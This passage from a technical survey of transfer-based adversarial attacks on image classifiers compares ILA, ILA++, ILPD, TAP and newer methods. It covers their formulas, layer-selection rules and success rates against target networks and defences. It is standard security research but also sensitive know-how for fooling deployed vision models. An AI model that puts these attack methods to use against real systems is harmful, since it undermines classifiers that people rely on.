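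In practice, ILAF improves little on ILAP. With ResNet18 as the source model, it lowered the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under attack by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points more than ILAP did. These figures used the best layer and weight for each target, and the best weight differed between targets, so an attacker who cannot test on the target would struggle to achieve the same gain.

### Results on CIFAR-10

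For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Huang and colleagues trained four networks to between 94.6% and 95.6% accuracy and attacked all 10,000 test images. The perturbation budget was 0.015 on the 0–1 scale, or about 4 on the 0–255 scale. I-FGSM ran for 20 steps, while ILAP used ten steps of I-FGSM to produce the guide and then ten of its own. The table shows each network's percentage accuracy under I-FGSM and then under ILAP, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Cells with the same source and target network show the effect on the source model.

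| Source model | ResNet18 | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.3 → 7.6 | 44.4 → 27.5 | 45.8 → 27.7 | 58.6 → 35.8 |
| SENet18 | 36.8 → 25.8 | 2.4 → 7.9 | 38.0 → 25.9 | 48.4 → 33.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 45.1 → 26.7 | 43.4 → 26.1 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 47.3 → 28.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 55.9 → 34.0 | 55.6 → 33.1 | 48.9 → 28.7 | 0.9 → 0.8 |

ILAP lowers the target's accuracy by 11 to 23 points on every pair of different networks. On ResNet18 and SENet18, it fools the source model slightly less often than I-FGSM does.

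ILAP's steps were three times as large as I-FGSM's, but this is unlikely to explain its gain. When Huang and colleagues raised I-FGSM's step size from 0.002 to as much as 0.02, SENet18's accuracy under attack stayed between 44.9% and 47.2% on a smaller set of images, so larger steps did not help the baseline.

An attack that transfers better on its own does not always make a better guide for ILAP. Adversarial examples made on ResNet18 using I-FGSM with momentum reduced SENet18's accuracy to 33.8%, compared with 44.4% for plain I-FGSM. When ILAP used each attack as its guide, plain I-FGSM worked better, reducing accuracy to 27.5%, compared with 30.6% for the momentum version.

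ILAP made its largest gains with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool examples from ResNet18 hardly transferred, leaving SENet18 at 87.4% accuracy, and ILAP lowered that to 43.7%. Much of this improvement probably comes from using the pixel budget that DeepFool leaves largely unused.

### Results on ImageNet

A demonstration in the released code, *Intermediate Level Attack*, uses ResNet18 as the source model and a photograph of a polar bear as the input. The I-FGSM version of the image fooled one of three other networks, and the ILA version fooled all three. DenseNet121 and AlexNet both labelled the ILA image a kuvasz, a large white dog.

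Huang and colleagues also ran a broader comparison with Inception-v3 as the source, 5,000 photographs and a budget of 0.06, or about 15 on the 0–255 scale. They took guides from diverse inputs (DI) and from TAP, the earlier attack on all hidden layers at once. With DI guides, ILAP lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7% on Inception-v4 and from 54.6% to 29.3% on Inception-ResNet-v2. With TAP guides, the drops were much smaller, from 21.5% to 16.3% and from 26.0% to 21.7%.

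In the conference version, ILAP led TAP by about 21 points on both targets. Huang and colleagues later found that they had normalised the images incorrectly, and the correction cut the lead to about 5 points. Even this comparison somewhat favours ILAP, because they chose its layer by testing on the target models and had to reimplement TAP without its original code.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020) provide stronger evidence in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, which retested ILA as a competitor to their own method. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 0.03, I-FGSM fooled ten other ImageNet networks 25.3% of the time on average, and ILA raised this to 56.5%. On PNASNet, the hardest of the ten, success rose from 11.9% to 37.2%. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the average over four networks rose from 43.1% to 77.5%. The reversal with momentum also appeared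 on ImageNet, where momentum did better than I-FGSM without ILA (34.9% against 25.3%) but slightly worse with it (54.4% against 56.5%).

ILA also depends on how long the baseline attack runs. On CIFAR-100, Li, Guo and Chen found that guides from about ten I-FGSM steps worked best. Longer runs produced worse guides, even though they made I-FGSM's own examples transfer better. Li, Guo and Chen suggest that the features from early steps overfit the source model less.

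The length of the baseline run may also affect how ILA compares with LinBP. In the LinBP study, ILA averaged 41.0% on five ImageNet networks at a budget of 0.03, while LinBP averaged 46.2%. On the same five networks, the ILA results of Li, Guo and Chen average 49.8%, even though I-FGSM did about equally well in both studies. The difference suggests that ILA's rank depends on its settings, which makes LinBP's lead less certain.

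### Choosing a layer from the source model

ILA has one important setting, the layer at which to measure features. The next table uses the 2018 version of the attack, with the flexible loss and λ = 3, because Huang, Gu and colleagues published results for every layer they tried. For each source model, it shows the accuracy of one target model after the attack. Layer 0 is closest to the image, and the last layer produces the class scores.

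| Layer | ResNet18 → SENet18 | SENet18 → ResNet18 | DenseNet121 → ResNet18 | GoogLeNet → ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | 33.4 | 37.6 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 36.5 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 56.1 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 49.6 | 42.3 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 39.4 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 44.4 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 37.3 | 30.0 | 42.1 |
| 6 | 43.4 | 36.5 | 27.7 | 40.1 |
| 7 | – | – | 29.1 | 37.0 |
| 8 | – | – | 41.2 | 34.5 |
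| 9 | – | – | 44.2 | 35.2 |
| 10 | – | – | – | 58.2 |
| 11 | – | – | – | 57.9 |
| 12 | – | – | – | 55.8 |
| I-FGSM alone | 44.4 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 55.9 |

A bad choice of layer can eliminate the gain from ILA. On GoogLeNet, moving one block later, from layer 9 to layer 10, raises the target's accuracy by 23 points and makes ILA worse than I-FGSM. Several early layers are also worse than I-FGSM. But Li, Guo and Chen found that on CIFAR-100 with the projection loss, even the worst layer of VGG-19 beat I-FGSM.

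A transfer attacker can't run this sweep on the target, so Huang and colleagues looked for a sign of the best layer within the source model. They made an ILA example for each candidate layer l and measured how far it moved the features at every layer k, relative to the baseline example:

$$d_l(k) = \frac{\|h_k(x_{ILA}^{(l)}) - h_k(x)\|}{\|h_k(x_{base}) - h_k(x)\|}$$

Here $h_k$ is the source model up to layer k. They call this ratio the disturbance. A value of 1.5 means ILA moved the features at layer k 50% farther than the baseline did. On ResNet18, the plotted values range from about 1 to a little over 2.

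Each candidate layer gives one curve, which usually peaks at that layer. The attacker picks the latest layer for which this still holds. For ResNet18, this is layer 4, the end of the third of its four main stages. The procedure requires one guide and one ILA run per layer for a sample of images, and it does not use the target model.

With the projection loss and an I-FGSM guide, the rule picked the best of the tested layers for ResNet18, SENet18 and DenseNet121. For GoogLeNet it picked layer 9, although layer 3 would have lowered the target's accuracy by up to 1.3 points more. Huang and colleagues first noticed the pattern on these same four networks, so these results are not an independent test of the rule. Li, Guo and Chen used the procedure on other networks, and the large gains they report for ILA suggest that the procedure at least avoids bad layers.

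Identifying the latest peak also takes some judgement. The 2018 paper chose layer 7 for DenseNet121 and the 2019 paper chose layer 6, though the change of loss may have altered the curves. This one-layer difference matters little on DenseNet121, but an error of one layer on GoogLeNet would ruin the attack. The best layer also depends on the guide. When Huang and colleagues generated the guide with one-step FGSM on ResNet18, the best layer for attacking SENet18 was the last one.

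The rule depends on the best layer being much the same for every target. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) supports this for a related group of attacks, whose best depth varied with the source model but followed a similar trend on all targets. But the best layer also depends on the method. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) also reports the best results in middle layers, whereas the attack in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) works best in shallow layers on seven of eight source models.

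### Explanations for the best depth

Huang, Gu and colleagues first explained the best depth in terms of shared features. Networks probably learn similar simple features in their early layers and diverge later, so an attacker should choose the latest layer whose features most networks still share. Choosing a later layer also leaves fewer layers above it that can dampen the perturbation.

They attacked each of the 256 channels in one layer of ResNet18 separately and tested the resulting examples on GoogLeNet. Channels whose activations varied more across the dataset gave more transferable examples, which they took as evidence that such channels carry information shared between networks. But a channel with a wide range may also be easier to disturb or have more influence on the output, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

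The 2019 paper replaced this explanation with three factors. Better alignment and growing linearity should help the attack as the chosen layer gets deeper, but excessive linearity near the output should eventually hurt it.

**Alignment with the best transfer direction.** Huang and colleagues define the best transfer direction with a large set M of different networks. They take the allowed image that fools as many of them as possible,

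$$x^* = \underset{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max} \sum_{m \in M} \mathbb{1}\big[m(x') \neq m(x)\big]$$

and divide its perturbation $x^* - x$ by its length. They estimated this direction with an I-FGSM attack on all four CIFAR-10 networks at once. They then passed that perturbation and an ordinary I-FGSM perturbation through ResNet18 and compared the resulting feature perturbations. The cosine between them rose with depth, from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the ordinary guide seems to get closer to the best direction in later layers.

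If poor alignment limits ILA in early layers, a better guide should help most there. Huang and colleagues tested this by using the multi-model perturbation as ILAP's guide. As expected, transfer improved substantially in early layers and only slightly in late ones.

Little can be concluded from the size of the improvement, because the multi-model guide was made using the target models' own gradients. The rising cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks. ResNet18 is one of the four networks used to make the multi-model perturbation, so both perturbations are designed to make it misclassify the image. Their effects on ResNet18 therefore have to become similar near its output, whether or not the ordinary perturbation fools other models. The experiment is stronger evidence that guides differ in useful ways in early layers and that much of this difference disappears in late layers.

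ILA treats the network above the chosen layer as linear, and this approximation improves at later layers because fewer nonlinear layers remain above them. Huang and colleagues point out that ILAP also gets stronger against the source model at later layers. On ResNet18, it was strongest at layer 5, where it reduced the source model's accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 3.3% for I-FGSM.

This supports the idea for the source model but leaves a gap in the argument. ILA uses the linear function whose slope points along v. Even if the upper network were exactly linear, its loss could rise fastest in another direction, as in the two-feature example with slopes of 1 and 3. Choosing a deeper layer can therefore remove the error from curvature without correcting an error in direction.

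**Excessive linearity near the output.** Huang and colleagues argue that transfer depends on the decision boundary that a majority vote of many networks would draw, rather than on the source model's own boundary. Just before the class scores, the source model's boundary is perfectly flat, but the majority's probably isn't. An attack that assumes a flat boundary would then overfit to the source model.

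Huang and colleagues tested this on two modified versions of ResNet18. Both had three extra linear layers before the last layer, but only one had activation functions after the extra layers. As they expected, ILAP's transfer fell off less steeply in the version with activations. But the activations also made ILAP worse earlier in the network, so there was less performance to lose. They tested only one network of each kind, so the result is suggestive at best, and they conclude only that extreme linearity "is associated with" poor results.

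A majority boundary may also not exist inside the source model. Two images can have nearly the same late features in ResNet18 but different features in other networks, which may label them differently. No boundary drawn through ResNet18's features could then match the majority's decisions.

The layer-by-layer results suggest a simpler explanation for the late decline, which is that ILA turns back into an ordinary attack. At the last layer, the features are the class scores, and the guide mostly lowers the correct score and raises a wrong one, so following it is almost the same as raising the cross-entropy. For all four source models in the table above, the target's accuracy after last-layer ILA is within one percentage point of its accuracy after I-FGSM. With momentum as the baseline, last-layer ILA loses most of momentum's advantage over plain I-FGSM. From ResNet18 to SENet18, for instance,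 the target's accuracy is 41.6% after last-layer ILA, compared with 33.8% after momentum and 44.4% after I-FGSM. The 2018 attack began its second run at the baseline example, which may have kept some of these results close together.

This would also explain why the disturbance peak disappears near the output. I-FGSM already moves the class scores about as far as it can, so ILA can't move them much further, but it can still increase the disturbance in the middle of the network.

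The three-factor account also predicts that transfer improves up to some depth and then gets worse, but the table does not show this single turning point. For all four source models, the attack gets weaker between layer 0 and layer 1, and the first layer is a better choice than several that follow it. On GoogLeNet, the attack works well at layer 3 and again at layers 8 and 9.

In GoogLeNet, choosing layer 3 instead of layer 2 lowers the target's accuracy from 58.3% to 34.3%, even though layer 3 only max-pools layer 2's output. With one fewer pooling step, the upper network is hardly any more linear, so a more likely reason is that a guide recorded before pooling includes changes to many values that pooling then discards, and ILA uses part of the pixel budget to enlarge them.

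## Better directions in feature space: regression guides and perturbation decay

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) takes its guide from only the last image the baseline attack produces. The baseline also produces several earlier images, and the source model's loss on each one indicates how damaging its feature perturbation was. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen used these earlier images to build a better guide, and later papers call their method ILA++. In 2023, the same three researchers and a colleague proposed intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), which has no separate guide.

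### Fitting a guide by regression

Suppose the baseline attack runs for p steps and visits the images $x_0 = x, x_1, \dots, x_p$. For each image, the attacker records the feature perturbation $d_t = h(x_t) - h(x)$ and the loss $\ell_t$. The next step is to find a vector w for which $w^T d_t$ predicts $\ell_t$. ILA++ does this with ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors:

$$\min_w \sum_{t=0}^{p} \big(w^T d_t - \ell_t\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

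If the rows of a matrix D are the feature perturbations and r is the list of losses, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w^* = (D^T D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^T r$$

The second stage is then the same as ILA's, with w* in place of v.

The matrix in this formula has one row and one column for every feature. At the layer used in ResNet-50, there are 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 numbers, or 200,704 features, so the matrix would have about 40 billion entries. But ten baseline steps give only 11 rows in D, and the Woodbury identity uses this to replace the large inverse with a small one:

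$$(D^T D + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - D^T (D D^T + \lambda I)^{-1} D\Big)$$

The inverse on the right is of an 11 by 11 matrix. (Both published versions of ILA++ leave out the inverse on the left, but the objective they derive from the identity is correct.) Multiplying by $D^T r$ and simplifying gives

$$w^* = D^T (D D^T + \lambda I)^{-1} r$$

The guide is always a weighted sum of the recorded feature perturbations, and the regression only determines the weights. The clean image contributes nothing, because its feature perturbation is zero.

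As λ grows, $(DD^T + \lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$. The guide shrinks towards zero, which has no effect on a sign step, and its direction settles on

$$D^T r = \sum_{t=1}^{p} \ell_t\, d_t$$

which weights each feature perturbation by its loss. If the attacker records only the final image, w* points along v for every value of λ, so ILA is the special case with one sample.

To see what λ changes, suppose a layer has two features and the baseline attack takes two steps. The first step gives the feature perturbation (1, 0) and a loss of 1, and the second gives (2, 1) and a loss of 4.

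| Guide | Vector | Second component relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| ILA | (2, 1) | 0.50 |
| ILA++, λ = 0 | (1, 2) | 2.00 |
| ILA++, λ = 1 | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.60 |
| ILA++, λ = 10 | (0.57, 0.26) | 0.46 |
| ILA++, λ → ∞ | (9, 4) | 0.44 |

Without a penalty, the regression fits both losses exactly. The first step implies that each unit of the first feature adds 1 to the loss, which leaves 2 of the second step's loss for the second feature. With a strong penalty, the guide stays close to the perturbations the attack produced.

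### How much the regression adds

The unpenalised guide looks better in this example because it identifies the more damaging feature. With ten samples and 200,704 features, however, identifying such features depends on small differences between similar steps. On CIFAR-100, with VGG-19 as the source model, Li, Guo and Chen found that small values of λ gave poor success rates on both the source and target models. The average success rate over four targets peaked at 79.55% with λ = 10 and was still 79.38% when λ went to infinity. They used the infinite setting from then on because it requires no matrix inverse.

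Before fitting, they also divided each feature perturbation by its length, because early steps move the features far less than later ones. This only raised the success rate from 85.27% to 85.53% when they attacked VGG-19 from a wide ResNet. When ten steps each give a perturbation of length 1, λ = 10 is already a strong penalty, so both good settings give something close to a weighted sum.

In the 2022 journal version, Guo and colleagues compared three kinds of regression in their ImageNet experiment with a perturbation budget of 8/255, where ILA had an average success rate of 60.0%. Ridge regression reached 63.4%, and support vector regression (SVR), which ignores prediction errors below a set tolerance, reached 64.0%. ElasticNet, which sets many of the guide's components to exactly zero, reached only 50.1%, and its success rate fell to 32.0% as they strengthened the penalty that produces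 the zeros. A good guide therefore seems to need many features.

The ridge regression version of ILA++ used λ = 10¹⁰. The finished I-FGSM examples had feature perturbations with an average length of 1,921, so the squared lengths of ten of them would add up to about 37 million, less than 0.4% of λ. In practice, this version was therefore also a loss-weighted sum.

The SVR setting probably removed even the loss weights. SVR limits how much weight any one sample can have. The limit was so low that nearly every step should have reached it, leaving a plain sum of the feature perturbations. Since SVR did slightly better than ridge regression, the benefit of ILA++ seems to come from combining several steps, and predicting the loss appears to add little.

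The steps being combined still have to come from an attack, because guides made from random noise transfer poorly. When Guo and colleagues added the noise to the features instead of the image, the success rate was even lower, at most 12.3%. They suggest that random feature vectors may not correspond to any real image.

### Early steps and repeated runs

Li, Guo and Chen found that ILA++, like ILA, works better with guides from 10 steps of I-FGSM than from 100, even though a longer baseline run gives the regression more samples. They tested this on CIFAR-100, transferring in both directions between VGG-19 and a wide ResNet, and ILA++ beat ILA at both run lengths.

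The later steps add little because they are similar. With a budget of 0.03 and steps of 1/255, a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit at the eighth step. After that, the attack can only reverse some of its earlier moves. Guo and colleagues plotted the perturbations and found that the later ones looked nearly identical. In a sum over 100 steps, the similar later steps outweigh the more varied early ones.

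ILA uses only one image and also does better when that image comes from an early step, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. If early steps overfit the source model less, as Li, Guo and Chen suggest, they may provide better directions as well as more varied ones.

If variety helps, the attacker can increase it by running several baseline attacks. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.03, Li, Guo and Chen combined ten steps of I-FGSM with ten of PGD and reached 62.8%, compared with 60.4% for I-FGSM alone and 60.8% for PGD alone. Guo and colleagues ran PGD ten times from different random starting points and reached 66.1% with SVR at 8/255, about two percentage points more than SVR with a single I-FGSM run.

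Starting from a stronger baseline helped more. Ten runs of linear backpropagation (LinBP) followed by ridge regression reached 72.2%, compared with 52.7% for LinBP alone, but the ten runs make the first stage take about ten times as much computation.

### Results against ILA

The next table gives the average success rates (%) that Li, Guo and Chen reported using guides from ten steps of I-FGSM. The ImageNet results cover ten target models with ResNet-50 as the source, and the CIFAR-100 results cover four targets with VGG-19 as the source.

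| Dataset | Budget (0–1 scale) | I-FGSM | ILA | ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.03 | 25.25 | 56.45 | 60.42 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 41.06 | 79.68 | 81.59 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 55.34 | 94.89 | 95.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 43.11 | 77.49 | 79.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 59.86 | 91.24 | 91.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 70.73 | 96.94 | 97.22 |

ILA provides most of the improvement over I-FGSM, and ILA++ adds about four points on ImageNet at the smallest budget. The gain is larger on harder targets such as PNASNet, where success rises from 37.2% to 42.2%. The two methods are almost equal at a budget of 0.1, partly because ILA leaves few failures there. ILA++ also removes a smaller share of those failures, about 4% compared with 9% at the smaller budgets.

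The extra success takes almost no extra time once the baseline run is finished. Making 100 examples on a GPU took 2.336 seconds with ILA and 2.340 seconds with ILA++, at 100 iterations each. ILA++ also beat ILA when the guides came from momentum, PGD or TAP. But as with ILA, momentum guides still worked less well than plain I-FGSM guides, with a success rate of 57.5%, about three points lower.

Li, Guo and Chen attribute the improvement to the size of the disturbance at the chosen layer. On ResNet-50, ILA++ disturbed that layer more than ILA did, although the source model's loss was slightly lower.

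ILA++ does not always improve on ILA, and the difference may depend on the settings. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, ILA++ did worse than ILA on all seven target networks and all five defences. On Inception-v3, for example, it reached 21.7%, compared with 33.4% for ILA and 37.4% for a plain momentum attack. The benchmark allows ten iterations and uses momentum by default, whereas Li, Guo and Chen ran the second stage of both methods for 100 iterations so that both would level off. These differences may explain part of the reversal.

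### Drift away from the guide

ILA++ changes the guide but keeps ILA's objective, the projection onto the guide. Li and colleagues, who proposed ILPD, argue that this objective is a weakness. The second stage can increase the projection while also moving the features perpendicular to the guide, and that perpendicular movement may not help fool any model.

A test of this on CIFAR-10 used a VGG-19 source model and a target with the same lower network, h. The two models therefore had the same feature space and differed only in their upper networks. The guide v came from ten steps of I-FGSM. The test measured each model's loss for feature perturbations with different projections onto v and different angles to it.

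Along a fixed direction, longer perturbations raised the loss of both models. With the projection onto v held roughly constant, perturbations that deviated more from v produced a lower loss on the target, even though they were longer, since a larger angle requires more length to reach the same projection.

ILA's perturbations had a cosine of about 0.90 with v, an angle of about 26 degrees, so their component perpendicular to v was nearly half as long as their component along v. They produced a lower loss than shorter perturbations that pointed exactly along v.

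This comparison is somewhat unfair to ILA. We can lengthen v by any amount inside the network, but there may be no image within the pixel budget that produces the result. ILA allows some drift in exchange for a longer perturbation that an actual image can produce. The experiment shows that drift is harmful, but not that an attack with a fixed guide could have avoided it.

### Intermediate-level perturbation decay

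ILPD reverses the problem. Instead of choosing a guide and trying to lengthen it, the attacker looks for an image whose feature perturbation would still be damaging if it were much shorter. At each step, the upper network receives the clean features plus a fraction ρ of the feature perturbation, and the attack maximises the usual classification loss:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell\Big(g\big(h(x) + \rho\,(h(x') - h(x))\big),\, y\Big)$$

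ρ is the mixing weight, a number between 0 and 1. (Li and colleagues write it as 1/γ, with a γ unrelated to the decay factor in the Skip Gradient Method.) Setting ρ = 1 gives the ordinary attack. With ρ = 0.1, the perturbation has to raise the loss even at a tenth of its length.

The shortened perturbation serves as the guide. The real perturbation points in the same direction and is 1/ρ times as long, and the attacker already has an image within the pixel budget that produces it. The perturbation isn't shortened when the finished image is sent to the target. If the upper network were linear along this direction, the full perturbation would raise its class scores 1/ρ times as much, but this isn't guaranteed in a real network, so Li and colleagues avoid extremely small values of ρ.

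The gradient shows where the effect comes from. Write $\tilde z_t = h(x) + \rho\,(h(x_t) - h(x))$ for the mixed features. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\rho\; J_h(x_t)^T\, \nabla_z\, \ell(g(z), y)\Big|_{z = \tilde z_t}$$

The constant ρ at the front vanishes when the attack takes the sign, unlike the Skip Gradient Method's decay factor, which weakens some paths relative to others. The lower network's Jacobian is still computed at the current adversarial image. The only change is that the attack evaluates the upper network's gradient at features closer to the clean ones, instead of at the adversarial features.

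| Attack | Vector passed back into the lower network |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Loss gradient at the adversarial features |
| ILPD | Loss gradient at the mixed features |
| ILPD as ρ → 0 | Loss gradient at the clean features |
| ILA | Fixed guide v |
| ILA++ | Fixed guide w* |

A three-class classifier shows why the location matters. Suppose the clean features give scores of 4 for the correct class, 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The attack changes these scores to −2, 7 and 0, and they vary linearly in between. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the correct class's score down and the wrong classes' scores up by the same total amount, split in proportion to their probabilities.

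| ρ | Scores that set the gradient | Upward push on class A | Upward push on class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, 7, 0) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | (2.2, 2.8, 0) | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | (3.4, 1.6, 0) | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| → 0 | (4, 1, 0) | 73.1% | 26.9% |

The ordinary attack now pushes the image almost entirely toward class A, which the source model already prefers. A different network might be more likely to confuse the image with class B, and ILPD still pushes partly toward that class. The ReLU masks in the upper network also change, since they depend on the mixed features instead of the adversarial ones.

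### Results and the choice of mixing weight

Li and colleagues first compared ILPD with ILA using the two VGG-19 models that share a lower network. The target's average loss was 4.08 under ILA and 4.54 under ILPD, even though ILPD's feature perturbations were shorter. This limits how much perturbation size can explain about ILA++, because a smaller perturbation in a better direction can do more damage.

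The practical gain in this experiment is harder to judge. An average loss of 4.08 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.7% for the correct class, and 4.54 to about 1.1%. The target was already badly wrong on most images. The shared lower network also removes one of the usual obstacles to transfer.

The main CIFAR-10 comparison again used VGG-19 as the source model, with separately trained targets. Every attack ran for 100 steps on the full test set with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the average over seven targets in the last column. GDAS is a network designed by automated search.

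| Attack | VGG-19 (different weights) | Wide ResNet | DenseNet | GDAS | PyramidNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 71.2 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 48.6 |
| LinBP | 78.2 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 16.9 | 56.1 |
| ILA++ | 79.8 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 47.5 | 18.9 | 58.9 |
| ILPD | 83.5 | 68.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 19.4 | 62.8 |

ILPD has the highest success rate on every target. It beats ILA++ by 3.9 points on average, but by only 0.6 on PyramidNet, where all the attacks usually fail. It also leads on ImageNet, by a wider margin.

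Two details of the comparison favour ILPD. Li and colleagues tuned ρ between 0.1 and 0.5 but ran the other methods with their published settings. They also added random noise (standard deviation 0.05 on the 0–1 scale) to the clean image at each step of ILPD, because ILA++ and one other method use random transformations. The noise makes the comparison with those two methods fairer, but I-FGSM and LinBP ran without any added randomness.

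Tuning is unlikely to explain ILPD's whole lead. Li and colleagues also tested four other source models, three vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer. For ILPD, they fixed ρ at 0.1 and split each model after its second block, while ILA++ used whichever layer worked best for it. ILPD still led by 17 to 24 points on average.

Every value of ρ below 1 improved on the ordinary attack. The best value was 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, where 0.1 was the smallest Li and colleagues tried. A smaller value might work better on ImageNet, but they left this for future work. The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of the random noise, because at ρ = 1 the clean features drop out of the objective, and any noise added to them would too.

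The success of small values of ρ raises a question about ILPD's motivation. As ρ approaches 0, the loss becomes nearly linear in the feature perturbation, and the attack simply maximises the perturbation's projection onto one fixed direction, the loss gradient at the clean features. Nothing then prevents the perturbation from drifting away from that gradient, just as ILA's drifts away from v. ILPD's perturbation does follow its guide exactly, but only because the method defines the guide as a shortened copy of the perturbation.

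So the advantage may come less from preventing drift than from using a better direction, obtained from the upper network while its prediction is still close to correct. Comparing ILPD, under the same noise, with an attack that uses the clean-feature gradient as a fixed guide would help separate these explanations.

### Mixing in other images

ILPD always mixes in the image's own clean features, at one layer and in a fixed proportion. Clean Feature Mixup, from *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), mixes in features stored from other images instead. It chooses layers at random and gives each channel its own random proportion $\alpha$, so the features become

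$$z' = (1 - \alpha) \odot z + \alpha \odot z^c$$

where $z^c$ holds the stored features and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The aim is a targeted attack, so the adversarial image has to keep producing the chosen label while features from unrelated images interfere.

Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, argue that random features are not the best interference, because nobody has optimised them to weaken the attack. Their method adds a second perturbation inside the network and adjusts it to work against the adversarial image:

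$$\min_{x_{adv}} \max_{\Delta z}\; \ell\big(f(x_{adv}; \Delta z),\, y_{target}\big)$$

The inner perturbation carries over from step to step, and only a random subset of layers updates at a time. Both gradients come from the same backward pass, so the attack takes about as much compute as an ordinary one.

Like ILPD, both methods weaken the adversarial signal inside the source model, and the image must overcome this. Liang and colleagues leave intermediate-level attacks out of their experiments, arguing that the attacks' losses are hard to adapt to a chosen label and that ILA needs an existing adversarial example. These objections apply more to ILA than to ILPD, which needs no existing adversarial example and could use the loss for the chosen label instead of the correct one.

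### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing feature-level attacks take many steps in pixel space but have roughly the effect of a single step in feature space, along one direction of feature importance. This description fits ILA and ILA++ well because their guides never change. It fits ILPD less well because ILPD recomputes its direction from the mixed features at every step, although the direction changes little when ρ is small. P2FA perturbs the features directly several times, then searches for an image that produces the perturbed features.

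Another recent attack, BFA, uses images from the middle of an iterative attack, as ILA++ does, but turns them into weights that distinguish features specific to the source model from features that other networks share. The next table compares the success rates of these methods, in per cent, in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
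|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| ILA | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 |
| ILA++ | 63.6 | 21.7 | 8.3 |
| ILPD | 87.4 | 72.2 | 44.6 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 |

ILPD's lead over the attacks with fixed guides is much larger here than in the ILPD paper's CIFAR-10 experiments. P2FA and BFA outperform ILPD on the two convolutional targets, but P2FA does no better than ILPD on the vision transformer.

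*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes perturbations that keep their effect when shifted slightly across the image. Adding this to the two older methods raised ILA's average from 25.5% to 33.9% and ILPD's from 55.7% to 60.0%, across nine networks, including the ResNet-50 source, and nine defences. BFA averaged 65.6% without the addition, but ILPD beat it on the vision transformer ViT, 62.0% to 46.0%, the reverse of their order in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. Both studies put ILPD far ahead of ILA, so that result looks secure, but the ranking of ILPD and BFA on transformers seems to depend on the experimental setup.

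## Attacks that weight features by their importance

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) takes its direction from a finished adversarial example, but other hidden-layer attacks work without one. The earliest of these attacks move an image's features as far as possible from their clean values, or towards the features of another image. Later ones estimate how much each feature contributes to the correct class, then suppress the features that support it.

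### Distances and target images

Writing $h_d$ for the source model up to layer d, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, maximise the usual loss plus two extra terms:

$$\ell(f(x'), y) + \lambda \sum_d \big\|T(h_d(x')) - T(h_d(x))\big\| + \eta \sum_i \big|R_i(x' - x)\big|$$

In this attack, called TAP, T takes the square root of each feature's size and keeps its sign, so a few large features can't dominate the distance. R averages the perturbation over small neighbourhoods of pixels. The average is close to zero when neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, so the last term rewards perturbations in which they change together.

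Zhou and colleagues include the distances because the gradient of the classification loss becomes very small as it passes back through a deep network, while the distances provide a strong gradient nearer the image. They include the other term because convolutions tend to smooth away a perturbation that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. The first reason is incomplete, because a sign step ignores the gradient's overall size, so the distances must help mainly by changing the gradient's direction.

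Using Inception-v3 as the source model, with five steps and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, TAP cut Inception-v4's accuracy from 97.6% to 22.1%. The basic iterative method (BIM) left it at 67.7% and the momentum method at 47.3%. TAP's final step gives it an advantage by pushing every changed pixel to the limit of the budget, but perturbation size can't be the main reason for its lead, because FGSM also uses the full budget and left the accuracy at 70.2%.

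TAP did not improve on BIM when VGG16 was the source model, leaving Inception-v4 with 28.1% accuracy, compared with 24.5% for BIM. Zhou and colleagues also tested TAP's two extra terms separately, using Inception-v3 as the source. The distance term caused most of the drop in accuracy on ordinary networks, while the smoothing term consistently helped against adversarially trained ones.

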